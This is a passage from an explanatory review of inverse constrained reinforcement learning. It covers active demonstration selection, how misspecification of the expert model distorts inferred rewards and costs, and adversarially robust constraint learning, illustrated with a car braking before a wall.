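In a second test, Villin and colleagues trained the learners on 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten small decision processes, then measured the largest loss on 1,000 new ones. The largest loss was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 when the learner took the ten in turn and 0.244 when it saw only one. These figures are for the version that skips the first phase, which did better than the version with the guarantee.

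The method handles only finite sets of states and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it has no safety constraints. The idea might still help with learning costs. Demonstrations from cars with different brakes, or on roads with different grip, would show how much of a driver's caution comes from the wall and how much from the car. But nobody would want to request a demonstration in which a crash is unavoidable, so some of the most informative settings could not be used.

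### When the model is wrong

In all of these cases, the learner knows that the dynamics have changed. But often the simulator is slightly wrong and nobody has noticed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed model of the expert, such as a slightly wrong discount rate, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They didn't study safety costs, but most ICRL methods use the same kind of expert model.

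Even when the true cost is known, a policy can satisfy the constraint throughout training and still break it in the real environment, as Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. They therefore look for policies that satisfy the constraint under a range of possible dynamics.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, build this kind of robustness into how the cost is learned. They show that a mismatch between training and deployment can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method trains the agent against an opponent, a second policy that interferes with the agent to simulate errors in the dynamics. The agent learns to act safely despite the opponent, and the learner then adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the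 demonstrations. Xu and Liu report that the method works in discrete and continuous environments.

The strength of the opponent determines how much protection the agent gets and how much performance it gives up. In the wall example, an opponent that can weaken the brakes to 2.5 m/s² forces the car to start braking 80 metres from the wall, even if the real brakes would stop it in 40. If the real brakes provide only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, so it still hits the wall.
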